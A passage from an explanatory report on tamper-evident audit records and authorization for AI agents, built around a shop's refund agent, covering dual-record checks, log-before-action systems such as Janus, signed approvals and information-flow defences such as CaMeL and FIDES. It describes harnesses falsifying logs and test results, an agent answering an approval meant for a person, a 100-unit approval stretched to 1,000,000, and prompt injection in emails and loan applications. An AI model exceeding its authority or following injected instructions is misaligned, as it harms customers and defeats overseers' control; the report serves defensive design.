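The two checks found all 28 falsehoods in the aider records that had passed hash-chain verification. The test was easy because the researchers had planted the falsehoods themselves and knew what to expect.

A harder test used 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek's model. Dai and colleagues had not used these runs to develop their rules for splitting records, and the checking program received one record at a time, as an auditor would. The program reported 109 of the 115 alterations: 38 of 43 invented entries, all 28 changed entries and 43 of 44 omissions.

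The false-alarm rate from this test is much less certain, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records. The program wrongly flagged one of the 115 honest records with the full list of exemptions, but 37, almost a third, with only those named beforehand. Most of these 37 false alarms occurred because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model and so never appears in its traffic.

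The researchers fixed every rule and exemption before running three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 honest records. It reported missing messages in 15 of those honest records, all from SWE-agent, but the messages were in fact missing. The researchers later added the other two harnesses under the same rules. The program reported 52 of 56 alterations, after a correction to the scoring of one format, and flagged none of 56 honest records as containing false entries.

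Rules too loose to catch anything would never raise a false alarm. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 honest records with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged every one. They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. It succeeded only by reusing genuine text, and a small change then closed that gap.

These are strong results, but 140 honest records is a small sample. None of them caused a false alarm, yet the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 agent runs a day would get 200 false alarms a day. Someone would have to investigate each disagreement between two records, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which record is wrong.

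### A harness that also lies to the model

Both records can contain the same false information. If the harness gives the model a false tool result, the proxy will log it as part of the model's traffic, and the harness's record will match.

Dai and colleagues built such a harness. It replaced the output of a failing test with a passing one before either the model or the record received it. It had a failing result to replace in 11 of 14 runs. The proxy's log contained the false result each time, but the surrounding computer's log contained the exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes, which normally shows whether it failed. By comparing exit codes, the researchers detected the substitution in all 11 runs, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

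An exit code shows little about what a program printed. If a harness changed the wording of a run's last tool output but not the result, neither check would detect the change. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was in such an output.

Even the exit code might not help with the refund. The study tested coding agents, which work with files and processes on one computer. A refund happens on the payment company's computers, so a harness that requested 450 dollars and told the model it had requested 45 could leave nothing suspicious in a local process log. Only the payment company's own record would reliably show that the amounts differed.

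### An operator who controls both records

If the shop runs the harness and the second writer on the same servers, its administrator could rewrite both accounts so that they agree. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest, and describe the ledger as a consistency check under the operator's control if nobody else has a copy.

The model provider may have its own record of the model calls. After the GPT-5.5 runs with the first three harnesses, the researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 calls. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the two checks gave the same findings when run on the provider's copies. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though these all matched too. An auditor who relied on the provider would have had no outside evidence for the other 158 calls.

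The provider's copies also cover only traffic with the model. They contain no exit codes, so they couldn't have exposed the harness that replaced failing test results.

### Storage and privacy

Dai and colleagues calculate that the second writer's ledger must be 1.08 times the size of the harness's record. In their own version it was 2.78 times the size, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the second writer saved each rewrite. An operator with 10 terabytes of agent records would need another 11 to 28 terabytes for the ledger. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, far less than the model takes to answer.

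Privacy is a harder problem, because a second company that kept the ledger would receive everything the harness sends to the model. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how people may collect, keep and redact evidence. That limit is especially hard to work within here, because the comparison uses the content of the messages.

The second writer could instead store a salted hash of each message, since the checks mostly look for exact matches. But a program comparing hashes couldn't tell harmless differences from real ones. The harness cline, for example, shortens long tool outputs before sending them to the model and keeps the full version in its record. A program with both texts can see that one is the beginning of the other, but the hashes would show only that they differ.

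### Who could keep the second record

Dai and colleagues ran both the harnesses and the second writer, so their study doesn't settle who should do the job for a real company. For the 450-dollar refund, there are several candidates:

| Second writer | What it could confirm | What it would probably miss | Why it might not be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company | The amount, charge and time | Ortiz's approval | The shop is its client |
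| Model provider | The refund request that the model wrote | Whether the money went out | It may also run the agent |
| Cloud host | The programs that ran | The reason for the refund | The shop pays for the service |
| Separate approval system | Ortiz's decision | The amount actually paid | The shop may administer it |
| Customer | The amount received | Everything inside the shop | The customer may be in the dispute |

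The payment company is the strongest witness to where the money went, because it keeps accounts for its own reasons and has little to gain from helping the shop hide one refund. It can also supply the number of refunds that should appear in the shop's log.

The model provider is a convenient choice for the second party because every request already passes through its computers, but it is a poor one when it also operates the agent. OpenAI both supplied the models and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so its copies of their model traffic would not have been a second party's record. The provider would also have to keep its copies long enough to settle later disputes, or an auditor would have to collect them soon after each run. Dai and colleagues fetched the provider's copies within 24 hours, but a customer might dispute a refund months later.

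A specialist company could run the proxy for many operators. The PCAOB's rule about intermediaries would be a sensible test for such a company. Under that test, an auditor should not rely on the company if the operator can override its controls. A proxy on the operator's own servers would fail, even if a different team managed it. It could still catch a faulty harness, which may be all an honest operator wants.

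None of the candidates could confirm everything about the refund, which supports Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal that each party record its own part. The shop could start with the payment company's list of refunds and an approval system that the harness can't write to. Together these would record the amount and Ortiz's decision without sending every customer's complaint to another company. A full ledger of model traffic seems worth keeping mainly where people are likely to dispute what the agent was told or what it tried to do, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

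## The view that no action should run before its record is safe

Comparing two records can show the shop that a refund is missing from its log, but by then the customer has the money. Some designers therefore require each action to be recorded before the agent can take it. Under their rule, the agent can't send the request for the 450-dollar refund to the payment company until the log holds an entry with the amount and Ortiz's approval. If the log can't store the entry, the agent has to hold the request until it can.

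The main argument is that records are most likely to go missing when something goes wrong. Almost any design will log an ordinary refund under normal conditions. But Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, points out that if an agent's program crashes between acting and logging, or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a prompt, its log is "silent or wrong exactly when it is needed". PayPal's lost events fit this pattern, since they clustered around shutdowns, full queues and broken connections.

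The order also determines what a crash leaves behind. If the agent acts before logging, a crash can leave a refund with no log entry, and nobody knows to look for it. If the agent logs first, a crash can leave an entry for a refund that may or may not have gone out, and the shop can ask the payment company about that one charge.

An entry written in advance can describe only the decision, so the system has to add the result later. In *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, a draft written for the proposed AUDIT working group, B (2026) sees an advantage in recording decisions, because the log can then include refusals and unused approvals, which a log of actions would miss. B calls refusals "the records most often needed and least often retained", but gives no figures.

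### Where the record has to be

Designers can mean different things by "safe", and the differences matter a great deal if the operator is dishonest:

| Before the refund runs, the entry must be | This also rules out | The operator could still |
|---|---|---|
| On the operator's own disk | Losing the entry in an ordinary crash | Rewrite the log later |
| Under a checkpoint anchored outside | A later rewrite that nobody can detect | Anchor two versions of the log |
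| Under a checkpoint that outsiders have checked and signed | A second version, if enough of the signers are honest | Write a false entry from the start |

Writing a record to disk takes milliseconds. The wait for an anchor depends on the service, and a refund that had to wait for a Bitcoin anchor could take hours. Witnesses can sign within about a second, as they do for Valsorda's keyserver, but if each refund needs their signatures, the shop can't issue refunds when too few witnesses are online.

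### Browsers that refuse unlogged certificates

Google's Chrome browser already applies a rule of this kind to website certificates. Under the *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate must come with signed promises from public log operators to record it. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs promises for two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. At least two different organisations must run those logs. Chrome rejects certificates that lack these promises.

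According to a US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, Chrome's enforcement began on 24 July 2018 and applied to certificates issued after 30 April that year. The notice warned that people visiting federal intranet sites whose certificates had not been logged would get connection errors.

A log's promise to include an entry is weaker than proof that the entry is in the log, so somebody has to check later that the log kept its promise. Google Chrome's design document *Opt-in SCT Auditing* rejects direct queries from the browser to the log because they would reveal browsing history, as CoSi's designers had warned.

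The shop could copy this arrangement. An outside custodian would sign a promise to log the refund within a day, and the payment company would refuse any refund without that signed promise. This would barely delay the refund, and if the entry never appeared, the auditor could use the promise as evidence against the custodian.

Chrome's rule, though very successful, has gaps that an agent's log would probably share. It controls only which certificates the browser accepts, so unlogged ones can still exist. DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, explains that logging was long required only for certificates meant for browsers. Google then gave issuers until 15 June 2026 to log all of them. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule if it can't get a log list less than 70 days old, and then accepts certificates without proof of logging. This is partly so that new logs can come into use on a predictable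 schedule.

### Apple's servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Before sending a request, the phone requires an attestation, a signed statement of which software a server is running, and checks it against a public append-only log of Apple's software releases. The phone sends the request only if a server is running a logged release, and encrypts it so that only such servers can read it.

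The phone does the checking, so a server running unlogged software can't bypass it. But the log lists software, not requests, and Apple promises to keep no trace of a request after answering it. The shop's auditor could learn from a similar log which version of the harness issued the refund, but nothing about Ortiz. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so phones may rely on a release before outside researchers can inspect it.

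### How Janus holds back a refund

Janus, an open-source system by Mustafa Arslan, applies the rule to individual actions. The agent submits a plan in which each step has a declared class, such as harmless, reversible or irreversible. In its stricter mode, Janus would handle the 450-dollar refund roughly as follows:

1. It looks up which checks the shop's policy requires and records them with the policy's version, so a later change of policy can't alter how it judges this refund.
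2. The agent proposes a refund of 450 dollars on charge ch-204. Janus finds that the policy requires a manager, and logs the proposal with a verdict of "escalate".
3. Ortiz approves. Janus logs the answer and then decides again, using only what the log contains.
4. It logs the new verdict. A proxy in front of the payment tool holds the request in an outbox, a queue of actions that may not leave yet.
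5. Once the whole plan is ready to take effect, Janus writes an entry that it is releasing the refund, waits for the disk to confirm it, and sends the request.

The third step makes it harder for the agent to get permission by supplying false information. If a rule depends on the customer's account balance, Janus can take the balance from an entry that another step published, so the agent requesting the refund cannot supply a different figure.

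An auditor needs only a copy of the log and Janus's public key. One program checks the signatures and the hash chain. Another applies the recorded rules to the recorded inputs for each verdict and reports any verdict that doesn't follow from them. It doesn't need to rerun the language model, which might give a different answer the second time.

If a crash interrupts the last step, when the request is released, Janus sends the request again to avoid losing it. Janus keeps an identifier that could mark the second request as a repeat, but the proxy doesn't pass it to the payment tool. A badly timed crash could therefore refund the customer twice.

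### Killing the program at every step

Arslan tested the ordering by killing the coordinating program at every point where its state changed, then restarting it. The fourteen scenarios included parallel steps, a failed reversal, a refused approval and a person who missed a deadline. Arslan killed the coordinating program 144 times with everything inside one test program and 81 times through the full server. Each time, the restarted work reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run.

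In a longer test, Arslan repeatedly killed the program that writes the log and found no damage to the log's integrity after 81,033 rounds over 72 hours. These are good results for a rule that many designs state but don't test. However, killing the program is a milder fault than cutting the power, because the operating system keeps running and can finish writing to disk.

### Fifty loan applications

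Arslan also put a real language model in charge of a consumer-lending desk with a 5,000-euro limit and wrote fifty applications for it. Twenty were ordinary, twelve asked for too much, ten contained instructions meant to manipulate the model, and eight were malformed. The model read each application and recommended whether to pay. A plain agent and one governed by Janus then acted on the same recorded recommendations.

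When the model's prompt included the limit, the model declined all 22 oversized and manipulative applications, and neither agent paid any of them. The interesting differences appeared when only Janus's policy contained the limit:

| Where the limit was | Over-limit loans the model approved | Plain agent paid | Janus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt and the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only in the policy, currency unit missing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
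| Only in the policy, currency unit stated | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The middle row is hard to interpret because the sentence that Arslan removed from the prompt was also the only one stating that amounts were in euro cents. Without it, the model rejected 11 ordinary applications because their amounts seemed inconsistent. Arslan restored the unit for the last run. Of the six loans that the model then approved, three involved no manipulation, including one of 15,000 euros for solar panels. The model approved another of the six, for 25,000 euros, because the application claimed that a branch manager had approved it.

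This result is weaker evidence for recording than it first appears. Janus refused the six loans because a separate program compared each declared amount with the limit. Arslan acknowledges that the plain agent would also have paid none with the same three-line rule. The rule checks declared amounts, so it could not catch amounts that the model had misread. Janus added a signed account of each refusal, and the audit program reproduced all 178 verdicts it checked in the last run. The crash tests are better evidence for putting the record first.

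### What Janus still takes on trust

The loan experiment used a more permissive mode of Janus. The agent's own software requested permission and followed the answer, with no proxy holding the payment. Software that ignored a refusal could still pay. Janus's log would then contain the refusal, but only the payment company's record would show the money leaving.

Janus doesn't anchor its log externally or use witnesses, so it meets only the first of the three standards. Anyone with its signing key could write a different history that passes every check. Arslan has designed external anchoring but has not built it.

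Even the first standard is hard to meet when a backup has to take over. Arslan killed the main program while it was writing and switched to a backup on the same computer that kept a copy of the log. The copy was missing one in 40 of the writes that the main program had already confirmed. An agent might have acted because of a missing entry. Preparing the loan experiment also exposed a fault in how Janus matched approvals to proposals, which Arslan has since fixed. Nobody except Arslan has deployed the system.

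### An agent that acts first

*Right to History* describes PunkGo, which records what agents do on a person's own computer and takes nearly the opposite approach. The paper summarizes the design as "the actor acts, the kernel records", where the kernel is the trusted program that keeps the log. The agent runs a command first, then submits hashes of its input and output. The kernel checks their format but not whether they match real input and output.

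The paper claims that the log is complete for actions that pass the kernel's checks and have enough budget. Each agent has a limited budget, called energy, so that it can't flood the log. In one test, an agent had 100 units and each file change used 15. The kernel accepted six changes and rejected the seventh without logging it. But PunkGo's agents change files themselves and report afterwards, so in ordinary use the seventh file might already have changed before the kernel rejected the change, and the log would have no record of it.

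PunkGo can also hold an action until a person approves it, and charges the agent a fifth of the action's cost if the person refuses. Arslan objects that this holds back the record but not the action's effect. That seems right for an uncooperative agent, because nothing forces it to wait before acting. The approach may still suit someone who wants a useful log of a well-behaved agent's actions, and it means the kernel doesn't have to run every tool itself.

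### Complete by construction

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) mainly argues that researchers should prove their published numbers came from a real computation, but it extends the argument to agents. Someone designates the actions that need a record, such as tool calls and file changes. The log is complete "by construction" if none of these actions can take effect before its entry exists. Telling an agent to log its own actions doesn't guarantee a complete log, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry.

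This approach ensures completeness differently from the coverage ratio C = M / N, which needs an outside count of events. If every refund really has to pass through the recorder, the shop needs no separate count. The payment company's list is still useful, because a refund that appears only there would show that the recorder can be bypassed.

Keita and Homan's own tool, K-Veritas, places a recording hook where the agent calls its tools, and the hook saves an entry before each designated action. An outside service signs the list of designated actions at the start of the session, so the operator can't shorten it later. It also signs the log at the end. But the hook runs on the operator's machine, and Keita and Homan concede that such software can't defeat someone who controls the operating system.

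The construction also fails if the agent has another route to the tool. For example, if the shop's agent has the password for the payment account, it can send requests directly to the payment company. Arslan describes a related system, Proof of Execution, which deals with this by giving the credentials only to the component that carries out actions.

Matching entries at the shop and the payment company don't show an outsider that the record came first, because the shop could have written its entry afterwards. B proposes that the action should use up an unpredictable code created at the time of the decision. If the payment company refuses any refund without such a code and stores the code with the payment, the refund can't have happened before the code existed, whatever either company's clock shows. B requires each code to work only once and to expire, since otherwise one old approval could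 cover any number of refunds.

If the shop creates the codes, it could issue one without keeping the entry. A code would be more convincing if it came from an outside recorder that creates each code only after storing the entry. The payment company would have to change its systems to accept the codes, and it would probably do so only if many customers were going to use them.

### What happens when the recorder is down

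Critics object that under this rule every logging fault would stop the system. PayPal avoids this danger by letting its metrics service fail open. The disruption depends on how often recorders fail, but even a reliable one will fail sometimes, probably when the system is busy.

Stopping when the log fails can also cause harm. Suppose a monitoring agent sees that a thief has taken over the refund agent and tries to suspend it. If the suspension has to wait until someone repairs the log, the thief can continue in the meantime, or at least use any route that bypasses the log. A hospital or power company could face much worse choices.

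Attackers can exploit either policy. If actions stop when the log is down, anyone who can block the log can shut down the shop. If actions continue, an attacker can block the log and then issue refunds without a record, so a general emergency exemption is dangerous. Apple took the strict view for Private Cloud Compute. It gave staff no privileged way to bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, noting that criminals try to steal that kind of access.

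Apple can follow this rule more easily than most operators, because a failed request usually does the user little harm. An operator whose agent handles urgent work may need exemptions, but it can decide on them before an emergency occurs.

### Flying with a broken recorder

Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*), an aircraft whose recorder fails after take-off may finish its planned flight. An operator may also fly it somewhere to have the recorder repaired.

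Operators other than airlines and similar commercial carriers get more time. They may fly for up to 15 days with a broken recorder if the maintenance records give the date of failure and a sign in the cockpit warns the pilot. They may have another 15 days if a qualified person certifies that the repair needs the extra time.

The Federal Aviation Administration explained these exemptions in *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1991). Strict compliance would have forced such aircraft to "land immediately" when a recorder failed. A trade association had asked for 120 days for repairs, but the agency called that excessive, partly because manufacturers reported that most repairs took about 15 days. Airlines, which had more spare parts, normally got at most three flight days, and only if the aircraft's other recorder still worked.

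The FAA's rules are a good model in that they let a journey finish, limit the time without a recorder and leave a visible trace of the failure. But the FAA relied on accidents being rare and on recorders having no effect on how an aircraft flies. A thief who disables an agent's log does so to hide what the agent will do next, so the chance of trouble is much higher while the log is down. An agent can also usually pause between steps, which an aircraft can't do in flight.

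### Rules for different kinds of action

The best reply to the objections is to apply the rule according to what an action could do. PayPal's engineers already make such a distinction between policy changes and ordinary requests. The shop might adopt these rules for an outage:

| Action | If the recorder is down |
|---|---|
| Draft a reply without sending it | Continue and mark the gap |
| Look up one customer's order | Continue for an hour, with a limit on the number of lookups |
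| Suspend an agent or block a suspicious refund | Continue at once and alert a person |
| Refund up to 200 dollars | Wait |
| Refund more than 200 dollars | Wait, or have a manager issue it by hand |
| Delete customer records | Wait |

An exemption for reversible steps is reasonable only if someone can actually reverse them. In another of Arslan's tests, five loans went out before a later step failed, and Janus took all the money back, but a real borrower might already have spent it. Reading data can also be harmful, because nobody can make a reader forget it. Copilot's missing audit entries concerned files it had opened and summarised, so an exemption for all reading would have excused that failure.

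If an exempt action runs, the log needs a gap marker, an entry showing that the action ran without the normal decision or record. The marker could include when the outage began, its cause, the rule that allowed work to continue and the number of actions taken. It serves the same purpose as the date in the aircraft's maintenance records, and an auditor can use it to ask the payment company about a particular hour.

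While the main log is down, the marker needs to be kept elsewhere, such as in a small store on another machine. It should be written when the outage starts. B recommends an entry when a system enters any state that others may need to know about, because a record made only when the state ends will never be made if the state doesn't end. An operator that writes its own markers could leave one out, but sending the first one to an outside witness would make that harder.

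The agent shouldn't choose which rule applies to its own action, since it could call a refund reversible to avoid the wait. The shop could assign a class to each tool in advance and have an outside service sign the list, as K-Veritas does for its designated actions. Anyone who added an exemption after a refund had gone wrong would then leave evidence.

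## Whether an agent may rely on approvals, permissions and memories it cannot prove

An agent can log a refund accurately and still have no authority to make it. Before sending a 450-dollar refund, a shop's agent might find the words "approved by Ortiz" in an email, in a message from another agent or in a note it stored last month. Some designers would treat all three as unproven claims and hold the refund until there is evidence of where the approval came from.

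### Proofs that the requester supplies

Operating system designers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when users wanted to run their own programs inside the kernel, the most privileged part of the system. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) described proof-carrying code, in which the kernel publishes a safety policy and each program must come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

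A signature from a trusted programmer would be simpler than a proof, but Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, considers it weak because trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. A proof doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. If someone tampers with the program or its proof, the check will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe.

Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, applied the idea to permissions, and it is now usually called proof-carrying authorization. Adapted to the refund, suppose the payment tool starts with three assumptions:

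1. The shop's personnel office can be trusted about which key belongs to which employee.
2. The tool has the personnel office's own key.
3. Ortiz controls refunds above 200 dollars.

The agent then supplies two signed statements. In one, the personnel office states that key K belongs to Ortiz. The other, signed with K, reads "refund 450.00 on charge ch-204". The first two assumptions and the office's statement show that K is Ortiz's key, so the second statement came from Ortiz. The last step uses Appel and Felten's definition of control:

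Ortiz controls F = ((Ortiz says F) → F)

Here F is the refund. Ortiz has said F and controls F, so the tool accepts F. If either signature is missing, the argument fails, and it does not rely on the agent's own assurances. Ortiz could also sign "if it is before noon on Friday, F", which would no longer prove F after that time.

The requester has to build the proof because the logic is so expressive that no general method can find every proof in it. Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, showed that software can often build the proof without involving the user. In their example, a professor posts exam answers that only students in the class may read, and only after 8 p.m. The server sends a student's browser the statement it must prove. The browser fetches the missing pieces, including a certificate of enrolment from the registrar,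 and the student sees the page.

Necula's proofs concern the program itself, so we can check them without trusting anyone. But mathematics can't establish that Ortiz approved a refund, so the agent's proof shows only that this conclusion follows from what Ortiz and the personnel office signed. If the office assigned K to the wrong person, the conclusion would be false even though the proof was valid.

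### What a click in the chat window authorises

Suppose the agent asks "Refund 450 dollars?" in its chat window and Ortiz clicks "Yes". The harness displays the question and reports the answer, so a faulty harness could show Ortiz the wrong amount as well as report an approval Ortiz never gave.

AIMS, the draft that requires tamper-evident audit records, forbids agents to rely on such a click alone. Under the July text (IETF, 2026), such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant, a permission that a separate authorization server issues. For example, the server could send a notification to Ortiz's phone, and Ortiz's answer would go to the server without passing through the agent. The draft notes that the existing protocol for such notifications doesn't fit well when the agent needs an answer in the middle of a task.

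*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) was the original draft of AIMS. By September, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own version. That gives AIMS more standing than the many drafts by individuals, although it can still change. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer.

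A grant also needs to be specific, since one that reads "may issue refunds" would cover any amount. Zhao's teaching case pairs the email backed only by a click with a properly authorised one, whose grant specifies the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The authorization server logged the approval at 10:02:11. The mail gateway delivered the email four seconds later and computed the attachment's hash independently, which matched the one in the grant.

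A grant for the refund would name the charge and the amount, so it wouldn't cover a request for 4,500 dollars or a refund on another customer's charge. An approval this specific can still cover several actions, so the agent doesn't have to interrupt someone for each one. Zhao's rule lets one approval list several documents for the same recipient, and Ortiz could likewise approve a list of twenty refunds at once.

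AIMS lets each organisation decide which actions need grants this exact, but it describes short-lived "transaction tokens" that a service can pass between its own components. These tokens stop working if someone changes a detail such as the amount.

### An approval for 100 that counted for 1,000,000

The fault that Arslan found while preparing the loan experiment shows what can happen without this precision. Janus had already passed all its own tests. It tied each approval to an attempt, meaning one try at carrying out a step, but not to what the agent proposed to do in that attempt. In simplified form, a test produced this log:

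```
verdict:   needs approval     amount 100
answer:    approved           "ok for 100"
verdict:   allowed            amount 1,000,000
prepare:   payment            amount 1,000,000
```

The agent changed the amount while its request for approval was pending, but the approval still counted because the attempt was the same. Janus also kept the pending proposal only in memory, so if Janus restarted before the answer arrived, an approval applied to whatever the agent proposed next.

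Janus's audit program missed the change because it checked each verdict separately. Taken alone, the third line was correct, because the attempt had an approval and the rules allowed approved payments. Only a comparison with the first line reveals the change. A hash chain wouldn't have helped either, since every entry was genuine and in its original place.

To fix this, Arslan made Janus store the proposal when it requests approval. Every later verdict on that attempt must be about the same proposal, so Janus would now reject the third line because 1,000,000 doesn't match the stored 100. The audit program also checks older logs for changed proposals.

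The first repair left five ways around it. For example, an agent could get approval for a proposal with no details and add them later, or Janus could accept an answer recorded before anyone had asked the question. Arslan closed all five. Then an outside reviewer had the agent answer a question meant for a person. The agent used its own name and key and claimed the required role, and Janus accepted the answer. Arslan has fixed that too.

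Arslan quotes an EU payment regulation that already guards against this in banking by making "any change to the amount or the payee" invalidate the customer's authentication code. Arslan also cites *Loopjacking*, in which Kumar reproduced the same failure in two agent servers. If a developer who was specifically trying to make approvals provable could miss this failure, other agent systems probably have it too.

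### Permissions passed from a person to an agent

The shop's agent relies on a standing permission for refunds of up to 200 dollars. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for the payment company to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed.

The design extends the protocols that let people log in to one website through another. It uses three signed tokens. The first identifies the person, and the second identifies the agent and may describe its limitations. The third is the delegation itself, which the person signs. It contains references to the other two tokens, the limits of the permission and an expiry date. Someone who copied the delegation couldn't simply attach it to a different agent, because the references wouldn't match.

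South and colleagues describe an agent that buys flights. The user could paste a card number into the prompt and ask the agent to stay within a budget, but then the limit holds only if the agent obeys it. They would rather have the booking site store the card and enforce the limit.

Limits on an agent's authority are harder to write precisely than to sign. A colleague would understand "small refunds only", but a payment system needs a maximum amount. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to be the only control, so they suggest that a language model translate the instruction into a formal rule, which the person then reviews. They leave testing how well models do this to later work.

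Agents also pass permissions to other agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey systems whose permission tokens can only be narrowed as agents pass them on. In such a system, the support agent could let a second agent refund up to 50 dollars, but not 500. They also point out that a delayed action can run after its approval has ended. If Ortiz withdraws an approval while the refund is waiting in a queue, a check made when it joined the queue is out of date.

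### Facts that institutions sign

Even a genuine approval may depend on facts that the agent can't prove, such as whether the customer returned the goods. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) draws on how institutions control powerful people. Before a doctor can prescribe a controlled drug, the prescription needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a different source. Nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts.

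For an agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. The agent tells a central service, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random request number and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent asks the responsible organisations to confirm those facts. Each signs its statement together with the request number and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, request numbers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. It refuses unless the rule allows the action.
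4. The hub carries out the action itself or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so, and logs the decision with its evidence.

In Salfeld-Nebgen's software release example, the rule requires that tests pass and cover at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers approve, and that no unresolved comments or serious security flaws remain. For the refund, the payment company could confirm that nobody has already refunded the charge, and the delivery firm that the parcel came back. The agent gathers this evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the other organisations' keys.

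The fault in Janus raises the question of whether this design ties a test result to the version of the software tested. The sample result contains the request number and "tests passed", but not the version. The hub therefore has to tie each request number to one version when it issues the number. Otherwise an agent could collect evidence for one version and release another.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. Facts can change before their expiry time, and an agent with a harmful goal might reach it through steps that each have genuine evidence. Collecting several signed statements also takes too much effort for most routine actions. It seems reasonable for a large refund, if the delivery firm is willing to run such a service, but not for looking up an order.

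### Labels for memories and retrieved text

Much of what an agent reads is unsigned. Emails, web pages and the agent's own notes can contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent saves such text in its memory, the text can influence its work long after the original message is gone.

One defence is to give every piece of data a provenance label, which records where the data came from. Software outside the language model keeps the labels up to date and checks them before any consequential action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. When the agent combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the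 result. For example, if Ortiz and Lee may read a complaint, and Ortiz and Khan may read the payment file, a summary of both may go only to Ortiz:

{Ortiz, Lee} ∩ {Ortiz, Khan} = {Ortiz}

Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward private mail to an outsider. The model may well try to follow it, but the checking software won't let the model send anything to an outside address once it has read untrusted text.

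An agent must keep source labels attached to the memories it stores. Suppose a customer's email claims that Ortiz always approves this customer's refunds, and the agent saves the claim as a note. If the note doesn't say that the claim came from the customer, the agent could mistake it for its own knowledge a month later. A labeled note can prompt the agent to ask Ortiz, but the agent still needs Ortiz's answer.

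Zhou and Zhang draw the same distinction more generally, saying that information can influence a decision without granting authority. A trusted staff directory might supply Ortiz's address, but that doesn't make it a valid source of refund approvals.

### What CaMeL and FIDES achieved

Strictly applied integrity labels would make the shop's agent almost useless, because everything it did after reading one complaint would depend on untrusted text. Two systems from 2025 reduce this problem by keeping such text away from the model that chooses the actions.

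*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. The first sees the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads untrusted data, such as a complaint, but can't use tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. The complaint can supply a value, such as an order number, but can't add a step to the plan.

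FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the main model plan as it goes. FIDES stores untrusted text under a name, such as x1, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the main model needs information from the text, a second model reads it and returns an answer in a fixed form. For a complaint, the permitted answers might be "damaged", "late" and "wrong item". An attacker's instruction won't fit into any of these answers, but it could still cause the second model to return the wrong one.

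Researchers tested both systems on AgentDojo, a standard collection of tasks and attacks for agents that use tools. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack. Without the rules, attacks got through FIDES and all the other designs in the comparison, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as comparatively modest.

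With the rules switched off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. When both agents had to follow the rules, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent with the model GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, presumably because the rules blocked the basic agent more often. Both models are now old, so current ones might lose less usefulness.

Some tasks remain difficult for any such system. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that need the same steps whatever the data contains, such as "Send Ortiz today's complaints," from tasks whose steps depend on the data, such as "Do everything on my to-do list." If other people can add to that list, the user has asked the agent to take instructions from them.

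Work in 2026 has mostly extended these ideas. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL's separation to groups of agents, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. It also predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes ToolFence, which checks where individual sensitive values came from. For example, it could accept a refund amount from the payment company and reject one from a complaint. Prudentia, also in the survey, considers labels while planning, so it asks for fewer unnecessary approvals. The survey compares how the systems work and what they assume, so it doesn't establish how much better they perform than CaMeL or FIDES.

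### The case against demanding proof

One objection to requiring proof is that most useful information is unsigned. Customers don't cryptographically sign their complaints, and most websites don't sign their pages. An agent that refused to use anything it couldn't prove would do customer support badly.

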